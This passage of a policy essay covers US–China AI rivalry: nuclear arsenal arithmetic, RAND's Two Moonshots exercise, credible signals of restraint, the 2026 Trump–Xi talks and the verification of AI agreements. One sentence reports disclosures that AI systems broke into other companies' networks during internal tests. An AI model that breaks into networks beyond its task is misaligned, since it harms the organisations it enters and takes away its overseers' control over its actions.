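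The Chinese authors thought China was behind, and some thought the gap was growing. China has not fought a war for 40 years, so it has little combat data for training AI systems, and some of its military records are still on paper. The authors also worried that an unreliable system might cause an accident that escalated, possibly to nuclear war. Their worry is evidence against the claim that China does not care about the risks.

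This should only partly reassure American planners. The same articles express hope that AI will eventually let China overtake the United States militarily, and Chinese doctrine calls for using AI to find weak points in an enemy's command and communications. The articles also predate DeepSeek's success and nearly all the effects of American chip controls, so Chinese officers may think differently now.

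Newer evidence can also be read in more than one way. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they can buy with a licence. He took this as a sign that China was trying to build its own chips and was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Few orders would also be consistent with China being in no great hurry to build AGI.

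### How fear could change nuclear forces

The Carnegie Endowment notes that China has sought for decades to be able to retaliate after a disarming first strike. The size of the force it needs for this depends heavily on how well the attacker can find its weapons:

weapons needed = survivors wanted ÷ (1 − share the attacker can destroy).

If a government wants 30 weapons to survive an attack and expects to lose 90% of them, it needs 300. If it comes to believe that AI will raise the losses to 95%, it needs 600, and at 98% it needs 1,500. A fairly small increase in the losses planners fear can therefore double an arsenal, and a rival would have trouble telling that buildup from a bid for superiority.

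China has about 620 warheads, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026), and forecasters widely expect about 1,000 by 2030. Fear of AI cannot be the main cause of this build-up, because outside researchers found most of China's roughly 320 new missile silos in satellite photographs in 2021, before the current AI boom. But that fear could easily become a reason to keep building. The United States is already reacting to the build-up. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names American concern about China's arsenal as one of the main obstacles to extending it.

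A government can also protect its missiles by planning to launch them as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. This costs less than building hundreds more missiles, but a false warning could start a war. If there were one serious false warning a year, and officers with half an hour to check recognised 99.9% of them, the chance of a mistaken launch over 20 years would be about 2%. If the officers had only a few minutes and recognised 99%, it would be about 18%.

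AI can also produce false warnings. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle thinks the incident could have led to human extinction, but a plan to stop one ship is weak evidence for that. The speed is still worrying. During Operation RYAN, KGB officers had to gather alarming signs by hand, whereas a language model can write any number of plausible reports.

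### RAND's Two Moonshots exercise

RAND has run exercises to see how American officials might respond to news of a rival's AGI project. In the Two Moonshots exercise, which Predd and colleagues ran six times, participants played senior officials advising the president, and someone playing the national security adviser led the discussion. They first learned that, according to US intelligence, the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company said it had crossed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI and asked for direct government support.

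The participants had to decide how much to believe each claim. Many wanted to speed up American companies with investment, looser energy rules or access to classified data. They disagreed about whether being first would bring a lasting advantage and wanted the government to be able to find out quickly.

Participants who expected a large first-mover advantage more seriously considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more likely. They also favoured responses that would bypass the government's normal procedures, leaving less time to discover that the intelligence was wrong. Participants who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

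An exercise like this is good at showing which facts officials would want and lack, but it cannot show how likely a real government is to take a particular action, because the players risk nothing and the designers chose the premise. With only six runs, even an outcome that never came up could occur in more than a third of runs over the long term, assuming the runs are independent. The exercise also cannot show that belief in a first-mover advantage caused the aggressive advice, because people who already distrust China may be more likely to believe in that advantage.

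### Can Washington promise restraint?

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. They call such a threat "trampling". They think it is far from clear that AI could give any country a decisive strategic advantage, but a rival that believed this was possible might still attack.

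A government that planned to trample its rivals would happily promise not to, so the promise alone proves little. Scholars of international relations look instead for costly signals, which inform a rival, or change a government's own incentives, by imposing some cost. One kind, called tying hands, makes a promise expensive to break. A president who makes a public commitment, for example, stakes the country's reputation on it. A rival has reason to believe the commitment as long as

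cost of breaking it > gain from breaking it.

If the United States would lose 15 by breaking the promise and gain 10 by bullying a rival, the promise is credible. But if AI later raises the gain to 100, a loss of 15 will no longer deter the United States. The rival can foresee this, so it has reason to doubt the promise today. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. AI could also make the loss matter less, since a sum that hurts now might be trivial to a much richer country. And American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gained by it.

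Intentions can change too. A new president may want different things, and so may the same president once domination becomes possible. Even an honest signal of what a government wants today may therefore not predict how the country will act later.

Patell and Guest accept that these problems would probably defeat a promise if a rival were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. Real rivals are less certain, which makes them easier to reassure. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it and a 40% chance that it would then trample China. The overall risk is 10%, so China attacks if it will tolerate no more than 8%. If US restraint lowers the 40% to 30%, the overall risk falls to 7.5% and China holds back, although it still does not trust the United States very much.

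Their options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and controlling who in government can use the most powerful systems. They also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which are steps that would make it very difficult or impossible to trample a rival. The more ambitious versions depend partly on technology that does not exist.

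Any promise would have to cover American companies as well. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power. The White House has also made it harder to reassure China by announcing a race for "global dominance" in AI. It could drop that phrase without giving anything up, though doing so would prove little about American intentions.

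### Resilience and worst-case planning

Mazarr wants the United States and China to commit formally not to attack each other's AI projects, the reverse of the threat in MAIM. He knows there is too little trust for promises to be enough, so his strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, adds better intelligence on rival projects, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind and, above all, resilience. Resilience here means protecting data centres and making the whole country better able to withstand AI-enabled attacks, through stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery and practice at working when systems fail.

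He compares this to the Cold War, when he thinks nuclear peace held because neither side could strike first without facing retaliation. A country that can withstand an attack has less reason to panic about a rival's progress, and its rival has less to gain by attacking.

Frelinger and Mueller put still more weight on surviving shocks. Their AGI Rideout strategy combines a sturdier AI industry with the means to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. They do not present it as a way to win the race or slow it down. Its great advantage is that the United States could start without China's agreement and without knowing whether China is racing. But China may see these countermeasures as a threat, particularly if they include better missile defences.

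Measures that make the AI industry more resilient can also undermine restraint. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the industry. This would make an attack harder, but it would also make it harder for China to see that the United States was keeping its promises, because China could mistake a hidden data centre for a secret project. Backup power, spare equipment and better cybersecurity do not have this drawback, so they are the better place to start.

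*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) argues for worst-case planning, although its title suggests a worst-case doctrine. Chorev and Predd note that American leaders could see many of the forces behind September 11, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms these might take. They want officials to plan for the hardest AI crises, whether or not those officials expect AI to advance quickly, and to debate strategies "with humility and caution". Officials can do all of this without believing that China has a secret AGI project, let alone attacking one.

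Officials who plan for a scenario risk gradually coming to expect it. Two Moonshots opens with a Chinese crash programme, much as nearly all of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 opened with a surprise attack. Officials who rehearse that crisis should also rehearse one in which the report of a Chinese programme turns out to be false.

### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap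 for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Presidents Trump and Xi resumed talks on AI in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). They would also speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

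The incident channel is needed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their AI unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. If an American model did this to a Chinese power company, Beijing might well take it for an attack by the US government. A quick message through the channel could explain that it was an accident, though Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it.

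But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the public statements do not explain who will staff the channel or what should follow an alert. The existing military hotline is a discouraging precedent, because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that Chinese officials do not want to talk until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days. A channel that slow could help with a misunderstanding about a ship's cargo, but not with a cyberattack that unfolds in minutes.

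Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he described the agreement as covering any "major military operation", which would leave out many decisions. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. In September, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University had urged the two countries to define "meaningful human control" so that they could not use the same words for different practices. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

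### What verification could confirm

How well a country could check an AI agreement depends on what the agreement limits. The table lists some possible promises and how well each might be checked, based on what is known about measuring AI and on the experience of weapons inspectors.

| Promise | How to check it | What a check could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| No data centres above a certain size | Satellite photographs, power supply, visits | Quite a lot, because giant sites are hard to hide |
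| No training runs above a certain amount of computing | Chip records and inspectors at declared sites | Activity at those sites, but not at hidden or rented ones |
| Tests before a model's release | Shared results or joint testing | How the tested model behaves, but not what else the company has |
| Prompt reports of serious incidents | Comparison with incidents that later come to light | Some failures to report, after the fact |
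| A human decides on any use of nuclear weapons | Descriptions of procedures, observed exercises | Very little, because software can change after the visit |

A limit on giant data centres would be the easiest of these measures to check, but it would not cover leading models trained at ordinary commercial sites. Inspectors inside AI companies could learn much more, though a Chinese inspector would presumably see less than METR did at Anthropic.

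The nuclear promise is almost impossible to verify, yet it may be one of the more reliable ones. A country that let AI launch its nuclear weapons would be in danger from its own software, so it has a strong reason to keep the promise even if nobody can check. The reason is weaker for uses of AI that bring a real military advantage, such as warning of an attack or choosing targets. CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and recommends that the two countries agree on narrower red lines. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes one such line, that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Neither government has endorsed it. Inspectors could not confirm compliance with this rule either, but each government would have good reason to comply,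 because an unauthorised attack on those systems could bring nuclear retaliation.
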